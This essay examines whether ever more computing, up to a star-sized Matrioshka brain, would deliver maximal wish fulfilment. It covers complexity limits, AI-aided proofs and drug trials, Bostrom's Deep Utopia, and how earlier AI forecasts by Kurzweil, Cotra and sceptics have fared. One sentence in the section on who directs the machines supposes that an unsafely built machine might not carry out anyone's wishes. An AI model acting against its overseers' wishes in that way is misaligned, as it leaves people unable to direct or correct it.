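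The satellite's main difficulty is getting rid of heat, and a Matrioshka brain would face the same problem. The satellite's chips can give off more than 100,000 watts of heat per square metre, but its radiators can get rid of only about 300, so each square metre of chip working at full power needs over 300 square metres of radiator. The satellite has much less than that, so it has to pause every 15 minutes to cool down. A shell at 300 K would radiate about 460 watts per square metre, so chips with the same heat output could cover only about half a per cent of it.

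Google's next large step is modest compared with the talk of a sentient sun. Google's *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* gives early 2029 as the target for launching satellites that each hold about as much computing as one data-centre rack. Engadget's *Google signs deal with Blue Origin* (2026) quotes Brandon Lucia, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who expects a network that works like a large data centre to "take years and enormous funds".

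All these satellites come from factories on Earth, so the number in orbit can grow only as fast as people build and launch them. The short timetables for a Dyson swarm depend on factories in space that use local material. Blue Origin has made solar cells on Earth from simulated Moon dust, but nobody has yet made one on the Moon.

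## Asking whether more computing would deliver the promised benefits

The argument's fifth premise is that more computing brings the promised benefits. This premise combines three claims: that extra computing makes machines more capable, that capable machines get results in the outside world, and that those results give people what they want.

Felten, writing for Princeton CITP in 2018, noted that computing had improved roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades but had not made us ten billion times happier. He explained that people don't value computing for its own sake. Someone has to find a way to turn it into better health or whatever else people care about, and he thought these efforts had sharply diminishing returns. This explanation is more useful than the comparison, which is unfair if taken literally because neither happiness nor health has a scale on which a ten-billion-fold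 gain would make sense.

### Walsh's doubts about runaway intelligence

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh gave six reasons to doubt that a machine able to redesign itself would become exponentially more intelligent and soon leave people far behind. He still believed that machines would surpass people, and at the time he expected this to take 30 or 40 years.

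One argument is that speed isn't intelligence. A dog that thinks faster still won't play chess, and Walsh quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that processing power "is not a pixie dust". The argument holds for a fixed program, which only gives the same answers sooner on a faster chip. But more computing also makes it possible to train larger neural networks on more data, and Walsh credits most of the recent progress in deep learning to that. Speed also matters a great deal once a machine can do the job. A chemist who thought a thousand times faster would get through nearly three years of thinking in a day.

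Walsh also separates skill at a task from skill at improving how one learns. By 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but people had designed every improvement to the networks. AI now does part of that design work, so the observation is out of date, though it is still uncertain whether the process can sustain itself.

Walsh adds that nothing makes human intelligence a natural tipping point, though he accepts that some level of intelligence might be one. Good's intelligence explosion requires only a machine that is better at designing machines than its designers were, so human intelligence doesn't have to be a tipping point for it to happen.

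His argument from diminishing returns is that if each generation of a system gains half as much as the one before, the system can improve forever without ever doubling its intelligence. This assumes the first gain is half the starting level, so that the gains are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. In general, the total gain approaches twice the first one, so if the first redesign made a system five times as intelligent, it could approach nine times its starting level. Diminishing returns guarantee a ceiling only if the returns shrink fast enough, and that ceiling may be high.

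Walsh also suggests that intelligence may have limits of its own, as the number of relationships a person can maintain seems to. Primates with larger brains live in larger groups, and the pattern implies that a person can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Walsh sees no reason to think people are close to the limit of intelligence, but little reason to think the limit is far above them.

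These five arguments count against a sudden explosion. They are much weaker against the claim that a star-sized computer would be highly capable, because its builders could have improved their software slowly, over centuries. Walsh's sixth argument, from computational complexity, applies no matter how slowly computing power grows.

### Problems that outgrow any computer

Computational complexity is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Suppose a planner can find the best combination of projects to fund only by checking every combination. Each added project doubles the number of combinations, because the planner can include it or leave it out. If a computer can check all the combinations of 50 projects in a day, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about 60 projects in the same time, because ten more projects multiply the number of combinations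 by 1,024.

The table compares this with problems whose computing requirements grow more slowly. In each case, today's computer can handle 50 items in a day. The last column shows the result after the fifty doublings needed to reach Bradbury's Matrioshka brain.

| How the cost grows | Today | Thousandfold faster | Fifty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 50 | 50,000 | 56 quadrillion |
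| With the square of size | 50 | 1,600 | 1.7 billion |
| With the cube of size | 50 | 500 | 5.2 million |
| Doubles with each added item | 50 | 60 | 100 |

On the hardest of these problems, a century of Moore's law and a computer the size of a planetary system would let the planner handle 100 projects instead of 50. Other problems can't be solved at all. For example, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and Walsh points out that no increase in computing power will change this.

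The technologist Ramez Naam used chemistry as an example of how benefits can lag behind computing power. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began, but modelling molecules is still hard. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, the computing required grows with the square of the molecule's size. Naam thought designing intelligence might be similar. If so, twice the designing ability would multiply the result by only 1.4, the square root of two, so an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

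*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes Naam at length and disagrees, arguing that an AI could match itself by making a copy, so it would never have to settle for a successor at 70 per cent of its own level. Naam's model also keeps the amount of computing fixed, though an ambitious AI, or its owner, would try to increase it.

### Good answers instead of perfect ones

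Gwern breaks the complexity objection into steps and thinks each one is questionable or false. The objection is that most tasks that need intelligence are extremely hard, so any agent can solve only small cases of them. The best agent would therefore handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals, get only slightly better rewards, and have little effect in the long run.

The theorems about hard problems mostly concern perfect answers in the worst case, and people rarely need those. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. With the obvious methods, the computing time grows explosively as the number of cities rises. Yet researchers have found the exact answer for one set of 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had a route for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible, which is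 less than 5 extra kilometres on a trip of 10,000 kilometres.

Better methods can also avoid the hard problem. Naam listed some cases of protein folding among the exponentially difficult ones. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, learned from known proteins to predict the shape that a chain of amino acids folds into, which avoided the difficulty of calculating the physics of every atom.

Walsh had partly anticipated this reply. He agreed that AI mostly uses shortcuts that work well in practice, but argued that for some problems even a good approximation is out of reach. In codebreaking, for example, a guess that is almost right is no help in finding a well-designed cipher's key by trial and error, and each bit added to the key doubles the number of possibilities to search. Fifty doublings of computing power would let a codebreaker search keys fifty bits longer, but the other side could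 offset that by making the key slightly longer. Gwern's reply is convincing for most of what people want from a computer, such as a good delivery route or a useful molecule, but not for problems like this one.

Gwern's other main argument is that small advantages can have large effects. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at 2882. The ratings imply that Komodo would score about 94 per cent of the points against him. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Similarly, a delivery company that cut its costs by one or two per cent could beat rivals whose profit margins are only a few per cent.

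This is a good answer to people who expect AI to have little effect, but a much weaker reason to expect benefits. A small edge in a competition can give its holder enormous power without making people in general better off. When a slightly better chess player wins nearly every match, the wins come at the opponents' expense. The delivery company's customers might get lower prices, or its owners might keep the difference.

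### A proof checked in a day and a drug that takes years

Gwern also quotes Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, who argued that people who work on computationally hard mathematics "need never fear for lack of work". AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) records that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed in November.

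Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's AI, Claude. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, serious work began on 6 October and the decisive step came on 15 November. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof would be far too long for any human to check.

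More computing helped both to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and to confirm it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than something similar, and that several independently written checkers accepted every step. In tests by the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, one checker took about 28 minutes to check the whole proof and another took about three.

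Medicine has a comparable success at an earlier stage. Insilico Medicine (2026) used generative AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. AI also identified the protein the drug acts on, which nobody had linked to such scarring before. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* gives the results of an earlier trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients taking 60 milligrams a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less.

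These results are promising, but the trial was too small and short to settle whether the drug works. On 9 September 2026, Insilico gave the first dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval. It plans to treat 320 patients at 47 centres in China for 52 weeks each. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval three to four years after the start of the trial "under favorable conditions". Half of all patients with the disease die within about the same time, so even then approval would come too late for roughly half the people who develop it today.

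A faster computer can't shorten the 52-week trial, because the trial measures how much lung function patients lose in a year. Unlike the Riemann proof, which contains everything needed to check it, the description of a molecule doesn't include its effects on a sick person, so researchers have to test it on patients.

Defenders of the premise can answer that enough computing would let researchers simulate patients. If a simulation reliably predicted the effects of drugs, researchers would have to prove its accuracy only once, instead of testing every new drug for years, which might eventually remove much of the delay. But to prove the simulation accurate, they would first need measurements from many real patients, including long-term outcomes, and no computer can supply those in advance.

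The delay also limits some kinds of progress more than others. If clinics ran a thousand trials at once, a thousand drugs could finish testing in the time it now takes to test one. Running trials in parallel would help much less where each drug depends on lessons from the last. Ten successive trials of four years each would take forty years, however quickly AI designed the drugs in between.

### More ideas than anyone can test

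A survey of scientists suggests that testing is already a common constraint. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science* (2026). The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, which in a 45-hour week is enough time for about 18 per cent more work. But 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25 per cent who said it had shrunk.

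Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44 per cent of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards work such as physical experiments and data collection. Among those who save time with AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

The survey relies on scientists' own estimates and recruited them through online panels, which may overrepresent frequent users of AI. A growing backlog of untested ideas isn't necessarily bad. If ideas become much easier to produce, the backlog will grow even if experiments speed up a little, and scientists with more ideas can choose better ones to test. The survey shows that what limits many scientists' work has changed, but it doesn't measure how fast science as a whole now advances.

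Two drug projects show how much faster designing can be than testing. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, Divergence Labs used Claude to produce about 35,000 antibody designs for a food-allergy treatment in a month. First experiments found 23 that did one of the two jobs the treatment requires. BigHat Biosciences used Claude with automated laboratory equipment to make and test about 1,010 antibody variants in ten weeks. At BigHat's rate, making and testing 35,000 designs would take more than six and a half years.

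BigHat's work also shows that automation can speed up testing. Its best variant bound its target more than ten times as tightly as the original. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate. They can also be prohibitively expensive. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up different sciences at different rates, depending on how well each can remove such bottlenecks, and suggests that AI could make it easier to find suitable patients for clinical trials.

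*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98 per cent of the academic scientists who answered its survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. All of them had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they are hardly a neutral sample, but their expectation is reasonable. However, the argument that more computing will lead to wish fulfilment depends on the much stronger claim that discovery will keep pace with computing.

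### Wishes that no computer can grant

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is the most detailed sympathetic account of a world in which researchers have overcome all these obstacles and machines can make and cure anything. The book assumes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of it. Human work then becomes unnecessary, including the work of improving oneself. According to Arena Magazine, Bostrom goes beyond unlimited goods to a "plastic" utopia, in which people can reshape their surroundings, bodies, feelings and even desires at will.

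Even there, some wishes would go unmet because they conflict. If one person wants a valley to stay wild and another wants to build a town in it, at most one of them can have their way. The definition of maximal wish fulfilment makes an exception for desires that physics rules out, but that exception doesn't cover this case, because each desire is physically possible on its own.

Goods that people value for the rank they confer cause the same trouble on a larger scale. If a hundred runners all want to win a race, ninety-nine will still lose even if technology makes all of them twice as fast. Scarce originals are similar, because a collector who wants the canvas the artist touched doesn't want a copy, even if a machine could reproduce the painting down to the last atom. As people become richer in everything else, they may well care more about things like these.

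Other wishes, such as for a friend's forgiveness or a particular person's love, depend on someone else's free choice. Computing could help people understand each other or give them better advice. It could perhaps also alter the other person's mind, but then the choice would not be free, and the wish would remain unmet.

The best reply in many of these cases is that a powerful simulation could let everyone win their own race, live in their own valley or, in an example from Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, spend a century as Napoleon with almost no memory of another life. This would satisfy people who want the experience, but not those who want to beat real rivals or protect the actual valley.

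In Bostrom's plastic utopia, people could also deal with an unmet wish by editing the desire. A runner who no longer cares about winning has one fewer unmet wish. But removing a wish isn't the same as granting it. If it counted, people could easily reach maximal wish fulfilment by editing away every wish that was hard to satisfy. That would require a very good understanding of the brain, but not a computer around a star.

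Bostrom worries most about the wish to be useful, because nobody would need anyone's help if machines could do everything better. Astral Codex Ten describes some of his remedies. One person could promise to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb would make a real difference to someone. People could also perform religious rituals or honour the last wishes of their ancestors, which a robot can't do for them. The reviewer finds the Everest scheme a little gimmicky, and doubts that even all the book's remedies together could let people make a unique contribution that affects many others.

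In a 2024 review also titled *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton reports that Bostrom concedes part of this. According to one leading theory, a meaningful life requires actions that produce something of value, and life in deep utopia would lack that. Bostrom answers that people could still find meaning by loving and appreciating what is good, and that immense pleasure and beauty might make up for any meaning they lost. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never works out how to weigh such goods against one another, so he can't show that the exchange is worth it. Bostrom may still be right that life there would be wonderful, but if some important wishes went unmet, it would fall short of the benefits promised in the argument from Moore's law.

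### Who directs the machines

Bostrom's opening supposition also sets aside the political problem. More computing lets its controllers do more, and they may not want what everyone else wants. They could use the same machine to cure diseases for everyone, to cure them only for its owners, or to help a government watch its citizens. If the builders failed to make the machine safe, it might not carry out anyone's wishes.

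The owners of a Matrioshka brain could be generous while giving up very little. If they gave away a millionth of it, each person on Earth would have the equivalent of a billion brains, by Bradbury's lower estimate. Even quite selfish owners might agree to that. This is a serious reply to people who assume that only the rich would benefit, but it fails if the owners want power over others more than they want computing, because giving people the means to resist would weaken that power.

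Wise government would not end the disagreements. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of people climbing a mountain in a zone where they have agreed that no machine may rescue them. If one of them falls and begs for help, someone has to decide whether to follow the earlier wish or the later one. A computer could predict the results of either rule, but people who accepted all its predictions could still disagree about which rule is right.

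### What would still be worth having

Even unlimited computing therefore couldn't deliver maximal wish fulfilment. Many wishes don't have these problems, though. A person can be free from pain, eat enough, live longer, keep a warm home or learn the answer to a scientific question without taking anything from anyone else. A world that met most of these wishes for most people would be far better than the present one. Hammerton is persuaded by Bostrom's account of how people might live well without paid work, through a culture that taught them to enjoy art, sport, nature, games and conversation.

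Most of these benefits also need far less computing power than a star-sized computer would provide. Suppose that each doubling of computing adds the same amount of benefit, as it roughly did for the ratings of chess programs. The first ten of the fifty doublings would then bring a fifth of the total gain, with about a trillionth of the Matrioshka brain's computing power. If each doubling added less than the one before, the early doublings would bring an even larger share. Felten's diminishing returns make the final machine less impressive, but they also mean that people would lose much less without it than its size suggests.

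## Scoring past forecasts of AI, by enthusiasts and by sceptics

Few readers can check every premise of the argument from Moore's law, but they can check how well its advocates and critics have forecast technology so far. Kurzweil has published dated predictions since the 1980s, and sceptics have been predicting the limits of AI for even longer. A fair comparison has to use the same rules for both, because it is easy to remember one side's hits and the other's misses.

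### Making a forecast checkable

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) begins by turning each forecast into statements that could prove false. Some forecasts need little work, such as Kurzweil's prediction that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Schmidhuber once predicted an "Omega point" around 2040, and nobody can score that forecast without first deciding what would count as an Omega point.

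Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is also vague. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines the term more precisely and puts the chance of meeting that definition by then at about 6 per cent. It gives Anthropic some credit for naming a date, but says intermediate predictions would have helped by showing sooner whether the forecast was on track.

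Forecasts written as stories are harder to score. In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year account of the future up to 2026. He told Collier, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that the method had worked better than he expected, but that he had never been confident of every detail. If a story has fifty independent details, each 90 per cent likely, the chance that all of them come true is about half a per cent, so it makes more sense to count the correct details than to ask whether the whole story came true.

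How a scorer splits a forecast can change the result. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer scoring his book marked the first half false and the second true. The forecast gets half marks if it is counted as two statements, but it is a miss if it is counted as one. Commenters on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a report on the scoring, add that predictions often depend on one another. If a hundred predictions all assume faster chips, they will mostly succeed or fail together, so they are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones.

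Forecasters should not judge their own forecasts, as Modis did when he counted his own milestones. The judges also need to know in advance how late a prediction can come true and still count.

Forecasts given as probabilities need another kind of score. The most common is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident wrong one scores 1, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The average score over many events is more informative than the score for a single event, because things with a one-in-ten chance do sometimes happen.

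### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described the world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Armstrong's group split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. The volunteers counted a prediction as correct if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 judgements, 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true", 46 per cent were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. A second group of volunteers, working under looser conditions, rated 30 per cent true or weakly true.

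Kurzweil scored far higher in reviews that he commissioned, with 102 of 108 statements judged correct (94 per cent) and 127 of 147 (86 per cent). Generous marking alone can't explain the gap, because he would still have scored only 68 per cent if the nine volunteers had counted every undecided or "weakly false" case as correct. Part of the gap may come from how each side divided the book into statements. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that he makes poor use of feedback, and they trust his model of steady exponential progress in computing more than they trust his judgement.

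It is hard to say whether 42 per cent is a good score. Many of the statements were specific, such as one that people would link idle computers over the Internet into virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. A random guess about something so specific would almost never be right, but a well-informed person's guess in 1999 might have been. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested asking non-experts, before the date arrives, which of Kurzweil's predictions they agree with. If they did as well as he did, his record would show little special skill.

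Kurzweil's twenty-year forecasts did worse than his ten-year ones. A panel of 34 volunteers judged 105 of his statements about 2019 and rated 12 per cent true and 52 per cent false. About a quarter were rated true or weakly true, down from 42 per cent for 2009. The panel unanimously rejected five statements, all about virtual reality, such as the claim that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into people's eyes.

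A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil had expected too much change in biology and hardware, such as carbon nanotube chips, but that his software predictions were much better. He predicted wide use of neural networks and of automatic translation in ordinary conversation, which would both have been hard to foresee from the methods of 1999.

Some readers of the 2019 results suspected that Kurzweil gets the events right but the dates wrong. He might be about ten years early, or things might take about twice as long as he expects. His 1999 forecast for 2029 would move to 2039 under the first rule and 2059 under the second.

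The 2029 date looks much more reasonable now than it did in 1999. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's 2002 bet on the date with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires a harder test, with two-hour interviews. A machine could pass that test and still be unable to do most jobs, so Kurzweil may win the bet without being right about human-level AI in any broader sense.

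### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Most people who put a date on human-level AI have no record to check. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

The forecast dates varied widely. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Both groups often placed AI about twenty years away. Of the 62 expert forecasts, 34 per cent gave a date between 16 and 25 years after the forecast was made, as did 39 per cent of the 33 non-expert forecasts. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed followed the same pattern.

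The database doesn't support the popular accusation that enthusiasts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of these (22 per cent) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala conclude that experts have no visible advantage in predicting when AI will arrive. Their comparison shows that experts and non-experts made similar forecasts, not that they were equally accurate, because most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived. If AI ever comes, forecasters who keep saying it is twenty years away will eventually be right. Someone who said so in 2012 was predicting 2032, which now falls within the range of serious forecasts. The same answer in 1960 was plainly wrong, so a later success would be weak evidence that the forecasters had learned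 anything.

We have good reasons to expect experts to forecast AI badly. Research on expertise finds that people judge best when they face similar problems many times and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts the arrival of human-level AI faces the problem once and may wait decades to learn the answer.

### Models, judgement and a different history

In many fields, simple formulas predict better than experts, often using factors that the experts themselves named as important. Armstrong and colleagues recommend this approach for AI and treat Kurzweil as an example, since his exponential model did better than his assessment of his own record. That is one case, and the database of dates doesn't test whether formulas predict better than experts, so most of the support comes from other subjects.

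A model is also only as good as its assumption about the kind of work needed to build AI. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish grind, which can be done with enough effort and money, from insight, which needs a new idea. They regard Moore's law as the ultimate example of grind. Their example of insight is proving the Riemann hypothesis, and they ask how anyone could predict when that will happen. People who forecast that AI will arrive once computers reach a certain speed assume that grind is enough, often without arguing for it.

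AI has since made this distinction less clear. It has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing for its Navier-Stokes solution. If companies can get new ideas by spending more on computing, progress that used to depend on insight may become more predictable. But the Navier-Stokes solution built on a method that mathematicians had developed over several years, so it doesn't show that computing can replace insight altogether.

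Armstrong and colleagues also propose testing a trend that comes without an explanation by asking whether it would still have appeared if history had gone slightly differently. They think Moore's law mostly passes this test. They find it hard to imagine a past half-century without exponential growth in computing, as long as technological civilisation survived and kept something like a market economy. Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones, which suggests that the market economy matters.

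Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which also covers the evolution of life and all human technology, does much worse. An asteroid could have delayed complex life by many millions of years. The ancient Greeks might have begun a small industrial revolution, or a second and deadlier Black Death could have destroyed Europe before the Renaissance. If any of these was possible, the dates on Kurzweil's curve depended a good deal on luck. Armstrong and colleagues call the broad law a literary device rather than a scientific theory.

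Kurzweil could answer that he predicts the shape of the curve, not the exact date of each event. A delay of ten million years hardly shows on a chart that covers billions. This is a reasonable defence of the early points, but not of the forecast for the 2040s or the recent points, where a delay of two centuries would spoil the curve. The test shows which other beliefs about history a person must give up to accept a trend, but it can't prove the trend false.

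### Cotra's forecast from computing power

Forecasters have long tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by comparing computers with the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the method back to Moravec, who first predicted that such AI would arrive in 2010 and later changed the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted that it would arrive in the late 2020s. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a much more elaborate version of the method, usually called Bio Anchors.

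Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train an AI model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI explains, she first estimated how much computing the training would take with 2020 algorithms, using six comparisons, called anchors, with the "training" of the human brain. The lifetime anchor is the computing a brain does from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the computing done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Three others assume an artificial neural network that does about as much computing as a brain, and differ in how much experience the network needs to show whether a change has improved it. The last assumes a model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

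| Anchor | Operations needed | Weight | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 9 | 5 |
| Neural network, short feedback | 10³² | 15% | 16 | 9 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 18 | 10 |
| Neural network, medium feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 21 | 11 |
| Neural network, long feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% | 25 | 14 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 32 | 17 |

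Cotra kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that all six figures are far too low. The last two columns are a rough calculation that starts from the roughly 10²³ operations used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and assumes that growth never slows. Cotra expected it to slow, partly because she capped spending on a single training run at 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. Her final estimate was about an 8 per cent chance of such a model by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

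The table shows growth in effective compute, which is the computing used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If chips and spending provide twice as much computing and better algorithms get twice as much out of it, effective compute rises fourfold. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra's assumptions implied growth of 3.6-fold a year, but that an estimate from later data is 10.7-fold a year.

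| After | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.6 | 10.7 | 3 |
| 3 years | 47 | 1,225 | 26 |
| 5 years | 605 | 140,000 | 232 |

The faster rate produces as much growth in five years as the slower one does in nine and a quarter. Cotra's forecasts for spending and chip prices were fairly close. She erred mainly by underestimating progress in algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30 per cent a year, whereas the later estimate is 200 per cent, or a tripling. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three quarters of the gap between the faster and slower rates.

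Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that a narrow test is easier to improve on. Halving every 16 months means efficiency grows by 68 per cent a year, so her estimate would have been much too low even without that adjustment. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the gains. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

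Speeding up her whole forecast in proportion would move the median from 2052 to about 2037. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model that also lets AI speed up AI research. Its median was 2043. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* reran that version with newer data and slightly different growth rates, and put full automation of the economy around 2030, with scenarios ranging from 2026 to 2035.

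The corrected rate could be wrong too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, all about three- or fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16- to 60-fold, but it measures how much less computing developers need each year to match a level of ability already reached. If even the 16-fold rate had applied to the leading models since 2020, effective compute would have passed Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor this year, without the transformation that was supposed to follow. Either the higher rate doesn't apply to the leading models or the anchor is too low.

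Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole method because he didn't believe that the amount of computing the brain does could show how much an AI would need. He expected researchers to find a new approach long before 2050. Astral Codex Ten argues that no such approach has appeared, that progress has been smooth and measurable, as Cotra expected, and that changing one number would have made her forecast look very good. Yudkowsky's supporters can point to models since 2024 that work through a problem at length before answering as a new approach. Astral Codex Ten says this change was too small to count, and that Yudkowsky was right to expect a shorter timeline than Cotra's but wrong about the reason.

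The anchors themselves are harder to defend. Most of the computing in the evolution anchor took place in the nervous systems of tiny worms, and it isn't clear what an engineer could learn from that. Astral Codex Ten replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so dropping them barely changes the result, but this doesn't show that the middle anchors are right.

Cotra's critics had a better case about her confidence. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that her elaborate model depended on one or two numbers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, added that Cotra had used single values for some of those numbers instead of ranges. Using ranges would have raised the probability of early dates.

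So far, the record supports Cotra's view that effective compute is a good guide to AI progress. It can't yet confirm the rest of the model, because no AI has had the effect whose timing she was trying to predict. The corrected forecast of 2030 matches what many people in the field now expect, but they have been reading models like hers for years, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

### When the sceptics were wrong

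Sceptics have made larger errors than Cotra's, sometimes after forecasting very well at first. In 1965, when many AI researchers expected rapid success, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and AI* for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He argued that early results in the field repeatedly led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties. He predicted that computers would struggle with ambiguous language and context, and that good chess programs were a long way off.

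Dreyfus was right about all of this for decades, though he was an outsider and his opponents included leading experts. Ten years earlier, the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, had proposed that ten men could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language and abstraction. The organisers included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the designer of IBM's first mass-produced computer. Armstrong and colleagues think a sensible person at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus, and would have been wrong.

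But Dreyfus also suggested that digital computers might be close to their limit, and that intelligent machines would need some other kind of hardware. A digital computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and digital computers now handle ambiguous language well. His long-term forecast was wrong, though his short-term one was excellent. The difficulties he identified were real, but researchers eventually found ways round them.

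The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar mistake about AI. In *The Singularity Is Far*, written in 2008 after he read Kurzweil's book, he guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. His main reason was that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions. He added that progress in transport and energy seemed to have slowed, and that he had learned from doing AI research that the field was exciting but had a very long way to go.

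Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was treating ignorance as knowledge. He argued that something nobody knows how to build will feel distant whether it is five years away or five hundred. According to Yudkowsky, heavier-than-air flight looked fifty years off or impossible both a century and five years before it was achieved. The reply was strong because it didn't depend on Yudkowsky predicting a date himself.

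Fifteen years later, in *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson largely accepted the point. He had believed he was being radically uncertain, but had demanded proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, not from those who expected little change. In his defence, he noted that hardly anyone had foreseen what larger neural networks would do, and that Yudkowsky had expected a revolutionary discovery instead. He counted Kurzweil among the few who got it right, but thought Kurzweil's dates too precise to come from a sound method. Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, commented that he found many of Kurzweil's forecasts wildly optimistic, but that they had turned out better than his own.

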